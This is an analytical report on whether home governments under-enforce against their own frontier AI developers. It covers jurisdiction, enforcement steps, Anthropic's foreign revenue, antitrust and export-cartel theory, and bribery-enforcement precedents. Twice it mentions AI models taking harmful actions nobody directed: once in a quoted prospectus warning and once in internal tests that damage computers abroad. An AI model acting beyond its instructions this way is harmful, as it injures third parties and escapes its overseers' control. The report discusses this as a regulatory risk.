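# Enforcement against domestic AI developers and international oversight of them

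## Home states, host states and foreign revenue

Anthropic is an American company that trains and sells Claude, a family of AI models used for writing software and office work. It is a Delaware corporation with its principal office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before selling shares to the public. It also has subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its models had behaved in unintended ways and might do so again, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning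 numbers* (2026). Such an action can reach a computer in any country with an internet connection, including one where Anthropic has no office and few customers.

The United States still has primary authority over the company. People disagree about whether a government in that position acts against its own AI companies as readily as the harm they cause abroad would justify, and about what other governments can do if it does not.

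A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its home state is the country where it has its headquarters and main operations. A host state is another country where it sells its service or where its systems have effects. ("State" means a country throughout; California and New York are called US states.) Main operations matter more here than a registered address. Anthropic's address on the cover of the filing, for example, is a downtown mail drop, as Mint pointed out, and an inspector could not examine a model there.

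Whether a state is a home or host state depends on the company. Mistral is headquartered in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, so the United States is a host state to both. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so it carries out part of the home supervision of French developers such as Mistral.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to prescribe, which means making rules that cover a person or conduct, from its power to enforce, which means making people comply. In the classic illustration, the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas in August 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* docked at Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court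 of International Justice found for Turkey on the president's casting vote.

The judges left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. They also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule or agreement permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. If the ship had sailed straight home, Turkey would have had the same law but would not have had him in custody.

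Later lawyers have criticised how much freedom the judgment gave on the first point, and most now look for a real link between the state and the conduct, such as effects within the state or the person's nationality. Effects are an easy link to show for AI services. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers a company that puts a model on the EU market wherever the company is established. So a host state can usually write a rule for a foreign developer without much legal difficulty. Enforcing the rule is harder, largely for the practical reason that the people, documents, machines and money are abroad.

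Australian or French officials who searched a developer's office in San Francisco without American consent would violate US sovereignty, even if their own law allowed the search. They can ask for help, usually under a treaty on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters, but American authorities decide whether and how to carry out the request.

Obtaining documents is a similar but milder problem. A host state can demand them from a local subsidiary, but the parent company is more likely to hold the records of how a model was trained and tested. If the parent refuses to hand them over, the host state needs a court that the parent has to obey. US federal courts may order a company to produce evidence for a foreign proceeding, but they have discretion to refuse. Access to the parent's records matters a good deal for AI because much of what a regulator would want to examine (training, safety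 tests and the developer's internal use of a model) happens before the developer has sold anything abroad.

Stopping a training run requires control over the developer or the computers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, as Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. All three suppliers are American, so a US court order could bind the developer and its main suppliers at once. A home state does not always have this advantage. If a developer trains its models in a data centre abroad, the host state has the physical power to shut the centre down.

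A California statute lets the state's courts recognise many foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. If a foreign regulator fines a company based there, as Anthropic and OpenAI are, and the company doesn't pay, the regulator therefore has to find assets it can reach. Anthropic's sales through cloud companies make this harder. At the end of 2025 customers had $909 million in unpaid bills for Anthropic's services, and Amazon and Google had the job of collecting 60% of that sum, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In such cases a local customer owes the cloud company, which in turn owes Anthropic.

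The home state can also apply pressure that need not be tied to a particular incident. In passages that IANS quoted, Anthropic told investors that future US export controls on advanced chips could constrain its international expansion, and it listed "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" among possible adverse government actions. The share sale itself was subject to home-state control, because Anthropic could not sell the shares until its registration with the SEC took effect.

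Other countries control how Anthropic's shares are offered to their own public. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company planned public offers in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and parts of Europe. In India, where no regulator had reviewed the prospectus, the company ruled out a public offer except under private placement exemptions, according to IANS. A host state can control its own market for AI services as well as shares, but this does not give it the power to enter an office in California or halt work there.

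### The steps of enforcement

It helps to rank the measures a government can take against a company by severity. The US examples below mostly concern the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition.

1. An inquiry comes first. Officials ask questions by letter or in a meeting, and the company may decline to answer.
2. A compulsory demand obliges the company to respond. The FTC's version is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony. The company can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, and if the company simply refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. A demand is not a finding of wrongdoing.
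3. An order or settlement sets terms for future conduct. Companies often agree to such terms without admitting fault. FTC orders commonly run for 20 years.
4. A fine takes money from the company. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the practice also broke a specific rule, so an earlier order often has to exist before a fine is possible.
5. A restriction stops some activity, such as the release of a model, a kind of training or an export. It can also reach backwards. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models that it had built from users' pictures.
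6. Prosecution brings criminal charges against the company or its staff. The FTC cannot do this itself and refers cases to the Department of Justice.

Cases do not always follow the list in order. A court may order an emergency restriction while an investigation is under way, and a settlement may include payment. Many inquiries end without any further step. The list is mainly useful for comparing governments. The first step needs no enforcement power, so a minister in Canberra can write to a developer in San Francisco as easily as an official in Washington can. From the second step on, the home state has an advantage that grows with each step.

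For the purpose of comparing enforcement, a government acts against a developer when it takes the second step or a later one to prevent harm or hold the developer accountable for it. Speeches, informal inquiries and voluntary agreements do not count. Nor does passing a law, since officials may never use the powers it creates. The government includes regulators, prosecutors and the attorneys general of US states. Private lawsuits do not count, although the resulting court orders can be just as binding on a developer.

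This line can be disputed at both ends. Counting a compulsory demand as action is generous to governments, because a demand takes up the time of a company's lawyers but may lead nowhere. Any claim that a government has "acted" should therefore include the step it reached and the date. The condition about purpose is harder to apply. A government may punish a developer over a contract or a political quarrel and give safety as its reason, or do the reverse. Visa measures against a company's staff would hurt the company, but they would be evidence of enforcement only if they were a response to some harm.

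### How much of the money comes from abroad

Foreign revenue is what a developer earns from customers outside its home state. It matters because a home government may hesitate to endanger export earnings, or may give too little weight to harm to foreigners. For a long time outsiders could mostly only guess how large this revenue was, because the leading independent developers were private companies with no duty to publish accounts.

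Anthropic's share sale has partly changed this. In September 2026 Reuters reported, from a copy of the confidential draft prospectus, that the company's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion and that nearly two-thirds of it came from the United States. Foreign revenue was therefore a little over a third of the total, or somewhat more than $1.5 billion.

The company has grown so fast since then that the 2025 figure is already a poor guide to the amounts. Muppidi and Hirsch of the New York Times reported from the public prospectus of 26 October that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. After the company amended its filing on 2 November, Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) that revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion. If a third of that came from abroad, foreign revenue would be about $11 billion, roughly seven times the amount for the whole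 of 2025. That share is a large assumption, because neither Muppidi and Hirsch nor Alba and colleagues gave a split by country for the first half of 2026; they described the revenue by customer and by sales channel.

The newer split is most likely to appear in the notes to Anthropic's accounts, since US accounting rules generally require a listed company to separate domestic from foreign revenue and to explain how it assigns a sale to a country. A split for part of 2026 would be weaker evidence than one for a full year, because part-year figures in a prospectus may be unaudited. A single foreign total would also not help every host state. According to IANS, the prospectus has no specific disclosure on customers in India, so an Indian official could not learn from it what Anthropic earns there.

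Anthropic's reliance on a few large customers also makes it harder to separate domestic from foreign sales. Reuters reported that two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If one of them is an American software company that builds Claude into a product it sells worldwide, its payments may count as US revenue even though much of the demand behind them is foreign. The official foreign share of revenue would then understate how much Anthropic depends on markets abroad.

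The second is how Anthropic records sales through cloud companies, which made up 47% of its revenue in 2025. It books the full price the customer pays and treats the cloud company's cut, about 16% of that price, as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice. The dispute makes little difference to the foreign share of revenue in 2025. Suppose that exactly a third of sales came from abroad. Subtracting the fees would make the foreign share about 30% if all the foreign sales went through cloud companies, and about 36% if none did.

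The foreign share of usage is much larger than the foreign share of revenue. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, and that use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in America, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). The company's statement is unaudited and covers only its consumer service. It can be consistent with a foreign revenue share of a third because consumers are a small part of the business and those who use the free version pay nothing. According to Reuters, subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, compared with about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by how much they use.

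Quoting the 80% figure as Anthropic's dependence on foreign revenue is therefore a fairly big mistake. Usage is probably a better guide than revenue to who might be harmed, but it is still a rough one, because an AI system can harm people who have never used it.

OpenAI appears to have published no audited split of its revenue by country. Hindustan Times reported that the company has postponed its listing until next year, so a prospectus that might include one is some way off. Anthropic's split can't stand in for OpenAI's, because the two companies may have quite different mixes of consumers and businesses.

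There also seems to be no audited public figure for Mistral or Cohere to compare with Anthropic's. Both will probably depend more on foreign customers as they grow, because the French and Canadian economies are each about a tenth the size of the American one or smaller. If foreign revenue makes home governments reluctant to act, the effect might be stronger in France or Canada than in the United States. This is a guess based on market size, and it could easily be wrong if governments and companies that prefer a local supplier buy enough from either company.

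## The argument that home states enforce too little

The guess that foreign revenue makes a home government reluctant to act comes from an older argument about whose gains and losses a government counts. Applied to frontier developers, the argument has three premises:

1. The home government counts all of a developer's profit, including profit earned abroad, because the owners, staff and tax authorities who share it are mostly at home.
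2. It counts only the harm that falls at home.
3. No other government can stop the conduct, or none can do so at a reasonable cost.

If all of these hold, the home government will tolerate some harm that a regulator would stop if it counted harm to people in every country. This is under-enforcement, a failure to act where the harm avoided across all countries would exceed the cost of acting. Even honest officials who calculate correctly would make this choice if they served only their own citizens.

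### Guzman's analysis of antitrust

The closest published version of the argument concerns antitrust law, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. *Is International Antitrust Possible?* (Guzman 1998) examines what policy a country would choose if its officials wanted only to make their own citizens better off. Guzman measured citizens' welfare as firms' profits plus consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. A merger may lower the cost of production, which helps both firms and consumers. It may also let the merged firm raise its prices, in which case consumers always lose more than the firm gains.

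Guzman concluded that a country that makes a product and exports all of it is best off with no antitrust policy. In one of Guzman's examples, two of the country's firms want to merge, which would raise their profits by $100 and cost consumers $130. The world would lose $30, but all the consumers live abroad, so the exporting country gains $100 and allows the merger.

A country that only imports the product makes the opposite mistake and enforces too much. Guzman gave the hypothetical example of a merger that would raise profits by $130, through higher prices and lower production costs, and leave consumers $60 worse off, so the world would gain $70. An importing country with power over the foreign firms would still block the merger, because it receives none of the profit.

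Most frontier developers have customers both at home and abroad, so Guzman's mixed example fits them better. In that example, a merger would add $100 to profits and cost consumers $150, and half of those consumers live in the firms' home country. The home government weighs the $100 in profits against its own consumers' loss of $75 and approves the merger. The country gains $25, but the world as a whole loses $50.

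In general, a country counts only the share of profits that its own firms earn and the share of consumer losses that its own residents bear. If its firms earn 75% of the profits and its residents bear 75% of the losses, its government will make the same decisions as a world regulator, even though it gives foreigners no weight. When the two shares differ, in Guzman's terms, net exporters regulate too little and net importers too much.

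Guzman argued against leaving enforcement to importers. Diane Wood, an American judge and antitrust scholar, had suggested that the best enforcer in a competition case is the country whose consumers are harmed. Guzman objected that such a country would ignore the effects on producers and block mergers that make the world better off. Importers that cannot reach foreign firms have a different problem, because they can do little about the harm however strict their law is. Host states are often in this position with AI developers.

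### Export cartels

An export cartel is a group of firms from one country that agree on prices or divide up orders for their foreign sales. It is the clearest case of a home state treating harm abroad differently from harm at home, because legislators wrote the difference into the law.

American firms that fixed prices for American buyers would risk prosecution under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. In 1918 Congress passed the Webb-Pomerene Act, which exempts associations formed only for export trade. An association must register with the FTC, and the exemption doesn't cover conduct that harms competition inside the United States. At first an association had to act as its members' selling agent abroad. *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (1993) recounts that the FTC relaxed this condition in 1924, after silver producers asked about it. An association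 could then qualify by only allotting export orders among its members and fixing their export prices.

Congress went further in 1982 with the Export Trading Company Act. Exporters can apply to the Department of Commerce for a certificate covering specified conduct, which gives them what the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act Guidelines* call an advance determination. The certificate protects them from criminal prosecution under the antitrust laws and from the triple damages that private plaintiffs could otherwise claim. Applicants have to show, according to Guzman, that their activities will not have harmful effects in the United States, but harm to buyers elsewhere does not disqualify them.

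In the same year, Congress narrowed the Sherman Act itself. The U.S. Code's *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024) applies the act to export conduct only if that conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on the business of American exporters. An American firm can therefore overcharge foreign buyers without breaking the act if Americans are unaffected.

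Export earnings were part of the stated purpose of the 1982 act. Congress's reasons, listed in the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*, include the effects of trade deficits on the dollar and the tens of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses that could export but did not.

Many countries besides the United States allowed export cartels. *The Changing International Status of Export Cartel Exemptions* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2005) surveyed the antitrust laws of 55 countries and found explicit exemptions for export cartels in 17 of them. Only six of the 17 required firms to notify the authorities or get their permission. Other countries didn't need an explicit exemption because their laws covered only harm to the domestic market.

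Some governments' views also seem to have depended on their position in trade. In the 1990s, Mexico asked the United States to repeal its exemptions, and American officials refused, saying the laws had helped US exporters compete. At the World Trade Organization in 2002, Thailand argued that most export cartels damaged developing economies and should be illegal, but that developing countries should be free to form their own. Egypt and China took much the same view in 2003.

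It is much less clear that the American exemptions did great harm. Levenstein and Suslow report that only six Webb-Pomerene associations were still registered in 2003, down from 39 in 1982. There were also 153 valid certificates under the newer act, but the legal scholar Spencer Weber Waller found that small export intermediaries and trade associations held almost all of them. In 1992 the economist Andrew Dick examined 16 Webb-Pomerene associations and found that on average they had raised export volumes by 15% and lowered prices by 7.6%, whereas a successful cartel cuts exports and raises prices. Only two industries in his sample showed signs of anti-competitive effects.

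The exemptions are therefore good evidence that legislators will ignore foreigners' losses, but poor evidence that those losses were large. Even a little-used exemption may do harm, though. Leon Brittan and Karel Van Miert, then members of the European Commission, complained in 1996 that exemptions prevent the authorities with the most information about an export cartel from helping the countries it harms. A host state that needs a developer's training and testing records could make a similar complaint about AI.

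The analogy with AI is also weaker because a developer generally sells much the same model everywhere. Exporters can charge foreigners one price and Americans another, so Congress could allow the first practice while forbidding the second. But a home government that permits a dangerous model exposes its own citizens too, which gives foreigners some protection. How much protection depends on how the harm and the profit are divided between countries.

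### A model of the home state's decision

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how this division affects enforcement. It adapts Guzman's mixed example to a government deciding whether to stop a developer's practice, such as releasing models after only brief tests.

If the practice stopped, the developer would lose profit *P* and its users would lose benefit *S*. Stopping it would also avoid expected harm *H*, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. A share *f* of the use is abroad, and so is the same share of the benefit and the harm.

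A regulator counting everyone acts when *H* exceeds *P* + *S*. The home government counts the whole of *P*, but only the part of the benefit and harm that falls at home. It therefore acts when

(1 − *f*)*H* > *P* + (1 − *f*)*S*,

or, after dividing both sides by 1 − *f*, when

*H* > *P*/(1 − *f*) + *S*.

Suppose that *P* is 60 and *S* is 20, in whatever unit of money is convenient.

| Who decides | Share of use abroad | Acts when harm exceeds |
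|---|---|---|
| Regulator counting everyone | Any | 80 |
| Home state | None | 80 |
| Home state | One third | 110 |
| Home state | Two thirds | 200 |
| Host state with no share of the profit | Any above zero | 20 |

Suppose the practice causes 100 of harm, earns 60 of profit for the home country and gives users 20 of benefit, and a third of its use is abroad. Stopping it would spare the home country's residents about 67 of harm, but the country would lose the 60 of profit and about 13 of benefit to its own users, a total of 73. The home government therefore allows the practice, although stopping it would prevent 100 of harm worldwide and give up 80 in profit and benefit.

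The threshold rises faster as the foreign share grows. It increases by 30 as the share goes from zero to one third, and by another 90 as it goes from one third to two thirds. About one third of Anthropic's revenue came from abroad in 2025, but the model depends on the foreign share of harm, which could be quite different.

The home government becomes more lenient as sales move abroad, even when it counts a dollar of profit equally wherever the customer lives, because more of the harm then falls on people abroad. Officials who worry about the trade balance might also value export earnings for their own sake, as Congress apparently did in 1982, and their threshold would then be higher still.

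A host government with no share of the profit weighs only the harm to its own residents against the benefit they would lose, so it acts too readily, as soon as *H* exceeds *S*. If the harm were 50, it would want to stop a practice that the world as a whole was better off keeping. A host state's complaint is therefore weak evidence of under-enforcement unless the harm also exceeds the developer's lost profit.

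### When host states threaten to close their markets

So far the model has assumed that foreign profit continues if the home government does nothing, but host states may respond by shutting out the product. Guzman pointed out that a country has considerable leverage over foreign firms that have substantial assets and do much of their business there, but little over firms that do only a small fraction of their business there, even if it threatens to exclude them.

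Let *p* be the probability that host states close their markets to the product unless the home government acts. The home government can then expect to keep only *P*(1 − *pf*) by doing nothing, and its threshold becomes

*P*(1 − *pf*)/(1 − *f*) + *S*.

If a third of use is abroad and the chance of closure is 50%, the threshold falls from 110 to 95. If closure is certain, it falls to 80, the same as for a regulator that counts everyone. The foreign profit is then lost whatever the home government does, so that government compares only domestic profit with domestic harm.

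Foreign revenue can therefore strengthen enforcement, because host states can threaten to take it away. On these assumptions, however, the threat only reduces the home state's bias. Unless closure is certain, a larger foreign share of revenue still makes the home government more lenient. With two thirds of revenue abroad and a one-in-two chance of closure, the threshold is 140.

The effect can be stronger if host states would exclude the whole company. Suppose the developer earns 60 abroad from all its products, including 20 from the practice in question. A one-in-two chance of losing all 60 costs the home country 30 on average. With a third of use abroad, the home government's threshold drops to 65, and it would act more readily than a regulator that counted effects on people everywhere. So a company with large foreign sales of other products might face stricter enforcement at home than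 one that sells only at home.

Closing a market also hurts the host state's own users, and a developer may be willing to leave first. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a game in which companies can comply with a rule, evade it by moving an activity to another country, or withdraw from the market. In a shorter account of the same work, they note that Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. If host-state officials expect voters to miss the product more than they fear it, the home government can give less weight to a threat to close the market.

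### Who owns the profit and where the harm falls

Guzman assumed that a country's citizens own all of its firms. He defended this with figures from 1991, when foreigners held 6.7% of the shares of publicly traded firms in the United States. A home government has less reason to protect profit that goes to foreigners. With a third of use abroad, the home threshold in the model falls from 110 to 104 if foreigners own 6.7% of the company, and to 80 if they own a third.

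In *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2012) studied the same question for banks with foreign assets, depositors and shareholders. Each kind of foreign involvement distorts the home regulator's incentives on its own, but they found that a balanced mixture may do no damage because the distortions can offset each other. Foreign investment could have similar effects in AI. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, reports that the Saudi government said in March 2024 that it would put $40 billion from its sovereign wealth fund into AI developers at home and abroad.

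Even if a developer has foreign shareholders, its home government would probably still have an interest in the developer's success, because it would collect taxes and its residents would hold most of the jobs. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which gained well-paid jobs and exports by attracting foreign technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, while other EU countries bore part of the burden.

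The assumption that governments give no weight to harm abroad is also too strong. Officials may care about foreigners, or about alliances and reputation. If the home government gave foreigners' harm and benefit half the weight it gave its own citizens', the threshold with a third of use abroad would be 92 instead of 110. Policy on export cartels has moved somewhat in this direction. The European Commission and many EU members dropped their explicit exemptions for these cartels during the 1990s and early 2000s, partly to reduce trade frictions within the EU. But Levenstein and Suslow warned that dropping an explicit exemption can leave an implicit one in place, with no duty to notify anyone and no continuing supervision.

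AI differs most from antitrust in where the harm falls. The victims of price-fixing are usually direct or indirect customers, so the harm occurs where the products are sold. Harm from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without release, including in tests, can occur elsewhere. A model that acts in an unintended way during a test could damage a computer in a country where the developer has sold nothing.

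The model can allow for this by giving harm its own foreign share, *h*. The home government then acts when (1 − *h*)*H* exceeds *P* + (1 − *f*)*S*. If the foreign share of users stays at one third and all the harm falls at home, the threshold is about 73. This is slightly too strict, because the government counts all of the harm but only part of the users' benefit. If the harm is instead spread evenly over the world's population, only about 4% of it falls in the United States, and the threshold rises above 1,800.

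Such a high threshold matters most for harms that are serious but limited. If a government expected a catastrophe, the danger to its own citizens would be reason enough to act, even if they were a small share of the victims. If it still did nothing, the more likely explanation would be that officials doubted the catastrophe would happen or thought they couldn't prevent it.

Internal deployment also weakens a host state's threat to close its market. A state that banned the product would lose its benefits and still be exposed to tests carried out abroad. It might impose a ban anyway to pressure the home government, but the threat is less credible because the ban would offer no direct protection.

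### Other reasons for not acting

A home government may fail to act against a developer for at least five reasons unrelated to foreign revenue, and more than one may apply in the same case.

**Industry lobbying.** Officials may favour a developer because it finances campaigns or has good access to ministers. Guzman noted that a policymaker who cares twice as much about producers as about consumers makes the same decisions as an unbiased one whose country produces twice as much. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a government is lenient because of lobbying or because of exports. In the model above, a government that gives profit one and a half times its proper weight has a threshold of 110 even if the developer sells nothing abroad, the same threshold as an unbiased government whose developer has a third of its use abroad. Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral partly succeeded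 in pushing EU regulation towards its own interests, and that technology companies in the United States have done the same.

A government may think that restraining its own developers will only help a rival state. Guzman's article explains the economic logic with an example in which several firms in different countries want to merge, and one country's government can stop only its own firm. If all of them merge, that country's firm gains $100 and its consumers lose $125. If the government keeps its own firm out, consumers still lose $80 and the firm gains nothing. The government therefore permits a merger that it would have blocked if it could have stopped every firm. An American official could reason similarly if they expect Chinese developers to cause much the same harm whatever American developers do.

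Home states may also have a military or political motive, which would remain even if restraint did not reduce sales. Aaronson lists national security and pressure from business leaders among officials' possible reasons for hindering foreign competitors. US controls on exports of advanced chips to China suggest that the United States will give up some export revenue for strategic reasons, although chips are a different product from AI models and different companies bear the loss.

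**Missing law.** An agency can't enforce a duty that the legislature hasn't created, and it may lack the power to impose a penalty even where a duty exists. The FTC, for example, has limited power to fine a company for a first unfair practice. Gaps in the law explain an agency's inaction better than a government's, because legislators decided not to pass the law. Lobbying or foreign revenue might have influenced that decision.

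Officials may lack the expertise to discover a harmful practice or prove that it exists. Lancieri and colleagues cite lack of technical capacity as a reason governments leave gaps in regulation open, especially when enforcement needs sophisticated monitoring or help from another country. Frontier developers hold most of the relevant records and employ many of the people who can interpret them, so this could seriously hinder even a determined regulator.

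Home states may enforce little because officials have considered the evidence and sincerely judged that the expected harm is too small to justify acting. If they are right, there is no under-enforcement. This explanation is hard to test, because people often find it easier to believe that a risk is small when acting on it would be expensive. Officials would probably make the same public statements whether the evidence or the expense had persuaded them.

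Comparing how a government treats cases that differ in only one respect would help test the explanations. For each explanation, the table shows the result to expect if it alone applied.

| Explanation | The same harm falls at home instead of abroad | More of the same total revenue comes from abroad | The developer is foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign revenue | More action | Less action, unless host states threaten closure | More action |
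| Lobbying | Little change, unless voters react | Little change | More action if the developer has less influence |
| Rivalry | Little change | Less action if officials value market share abroad | More action if it comes from the rival state |
| Missing law | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Missing expertise | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Sincere judgement | Little change | Little change | Little change |

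The first comparison is probably the easiest to make, but its results could easily be overinterpreted. A government that acts on harm at home and ignores equal harm abroad is discounting foreigners, which supports one premise of the argument. But it might do so without considering the developer's revenue. Comparing revenue shares is more direct, but it would require two developers of similar size with the same home state, or one developer before and after its foreign share changed, with similar conduct in either case. There are few frontier developers, and most have published little about where their revenue comes from, so a convincing comparison of this kind may be years away.

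Internal records could be more conclusive than either comparison. A memo showing that officials weighed lost exports before dropping an investigation would be strong evidence for the foreign-revenue explanation. If records showed that staff judged the risk serious and officials then decided to do nothing, that would count against the idea that officials sincerely thought the risk was small. Lobbying disclosures are weaker evidence, because companies lobby governments that already agree with them as well as those they hope to persuade.

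Timing can also help explain why a state enforces too little. If law or expertise was the obstacle, enforcement should increase within a few years of a new statute or the hiring of technical staff. If it doesn't, officials more likely have some other reason not to act, though a new agency might need longer to bring its first case. If officials begin to act soon after a large host state threatens to close its market, while the law, the staff and the evidence of harm stay the same, it would be reasonable to infer that the risk of losing foreign revenue had strengthened enforcement.

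## How other industries' regulators treated home firms

Older industries have a much longer enforcement record than AI. Researchers have compared the penalties that American prosecutors imposed on domestic and foreign companies for bribery. In car emissions and aircraft safety, the dates show which regulator acted first. In a few cases, there is also evidence of what officials considered when they made their decisions.

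### Penalties for foreign bribery

When a company bribes a foreign official, its home country benefits from the profit, while most of the harm falls abroad, on the official's fellow citizens and the rivals who lost the contract. A government that didn't care about foreigners would have almost no reason to stop it. For a long time most governments didn't try, and Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999.

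The United States was the early exception. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, after the SEC found that American companies had paid millions of dollars to foreign officials. Legislators wanted to restore public confidence in business, according to *Pattern or Paranoia* (Luskin and Vuona, 2026). The act also covers foreign companies with securities on US exchanges and, since 1998, foreign companies that carry out any part of a bribery scheme on US territory. American prosecutors therefore use the same statute against home and foreign firms.

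*FCPA Enforcement Against U.S. and Non-U.S. Companies* puts the average cost of resolving an FCPA case at $72.3 million for foreign companies and $17.6 million for American ones. This raw difference could mean that prosecutors favour home firms, or that they pursue foreign firms only when the bribes are large.

The largest estimate comes from a study of corporate crime in general, *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett 2011). It covers 1,011 federal convictions of companies from 2001 to 2010, including 142 of firms incorporated abroad. The average fine was $38.1 million for foreign firms and $7.5 million for domestic ones. Garrett also ran a regression on the 918 cases with complete data, controlling for the type of crime and whether the firm was publicly listed. He estimated that a foreign firm's fine was 22 times as large as a comparable domestic firm's (95% confidence interval 12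 to 41).

That multiple is easy to misread because Garrett used the logarithm of the fine plus one dollar, to include the 135 of 918 firms that paid no fine. On that scale, going from nothing to $1,000 counts as much as going from $1,000 to $1 million, so the result depends heavily on which firms paid nothing, and many convicted domestic firms were small or already defunct. The regression also did not control for a firm's size or how serious the crime was. Garrett did not claim that prosecutors treated similar firms differently, and suggested that they might pursue foreign firms only in the more serious cases.

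Figures in the same article on deferred and non-prosecution agreements also support this reading. Large companies often avoid conviction through these agreements, usually by paying a fine and promising reforms. Garrett found 185 of them, 33 with foreign firms, and about two thirds of the companies in each group were publicly listed. The average fine was $26.4 million for the foreign firms and about $24 million for all of them, so the gap nearly disappears among companies that resemble each other more closely. The gap remained in the wider totals. In a later count of more than 2,250 convictions and settlements, which the University of Virginia reported, Garrett found average fines of $35 million for foreign firms and $4.7 million for domestic ones.

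Choi and Davis (2014), in *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, studied only bribery cases resolved from 2004 to 2011. After accounting for how egregious and extensive the bribes were, they found that sanctions in a case were higher when the ultimate parent company was foreign. *Severity of US sanctions against foreign firms*, which covers 1978 to 2019, also reports higher penalties for foreign firms after controls.

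Choi and Davis then added up the sanctions for each pair of countries, such as French companies bribing Chinese officials, and compared the totals with an estimate of how much bribery took place. In total, the United States punished its own companies more than their estimated share of the bribery would suggest, though more lightly in each case. The total was probably higher, they suggested, because American officials can get evidence more easily from American companies. Totals were also higher where the company's home country had a cooperation agreement with US regulators.

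Luskin and Vuona examined 82 bribery cases that the Department of Justice resolved between April 2016 and January 2025, 42 involving American companies and 40 involving foreign ones. To compare similar cases, they recorded the severity of the bribery, the company's history, and whether the company had reported itself, cooperated and corrected the problem. American companies received 78% of the 23 decisions not to prosecute, while foreign companies entered 71% of the 21 guilty pleas. They attribute most of the difference to conduct after the bribery. American companies more often reported themselves, and the foreign group included more repeat offenders.

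Luskin and Vuona found some exceptions. The department dropped its investigations of Halliburton and Orthofix although both had settled earlier bribery cases, and it declined to prosecute Cognizant although senior executives had been involved. Only one foreign company, the Italian oil group Eni, had a similar outcome. Luskin and Vuona considered these cases too few to show a trend, and they found that the department had also been lenient towards foreign firms with bad records, such as ABB and SAP.

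The conclusion depends on whether it is fair to control for cooperation. Prosecutors decide how much credit a company has earned for cooperating. If they judged foreign companies' cooperation more harshly, controlling for it would hide that bias. Foreign companies may also find it harder to cooperate. French law, for instance, restricts the documents a company may hand to foreign authorities. But a company that reports its own crime saves prosecutors a great deal of work, and it would be odd to ignore that.

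The timing of cases provides some evidence of bias. Cohen and Li (2024), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, found that the probability of a case against a foreign firm rose by more than 21% ahead of Senate elections, with no comparable rise for multinationals based in the senators' states. The cases brought before elections also tended to be weaker. Senate elections are unrelated to a company's foreign earnings, so the pattern looks like a result of domestic politics.

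All these studies count only cases that officials brought or at least closed on the record, so they miss bribery by home firms that nobody investigated. Under-enforcement would consist mostly of such cases. Even so, the 42 American companies in Luskin and Vuona's sample are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because a government that ignored harm to foreigners would hardly have investigated them.

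### Britain and BAE Systems

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, had bribed Saudi officials to win and keep contracts for military aircraft. In November 2005 BAE's lawyers asked the Attorney General to stop the inquiry. They argued that the investigation would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and cost Britain a very large export order. The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, and the Attorney General consulted ministers and decided in January 2006 to carry on.

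In 2006, investigators sought records of Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then warned the British government that the kingdom would abandon a planned purchase of Typhoon fighters and stop cooperating against terrorism unless the inquiry stopped. On 14 December 2006, Wardle ended the Saudi part of the investigation. He cited the danger to national security and said he had given no weight to commercial interests.

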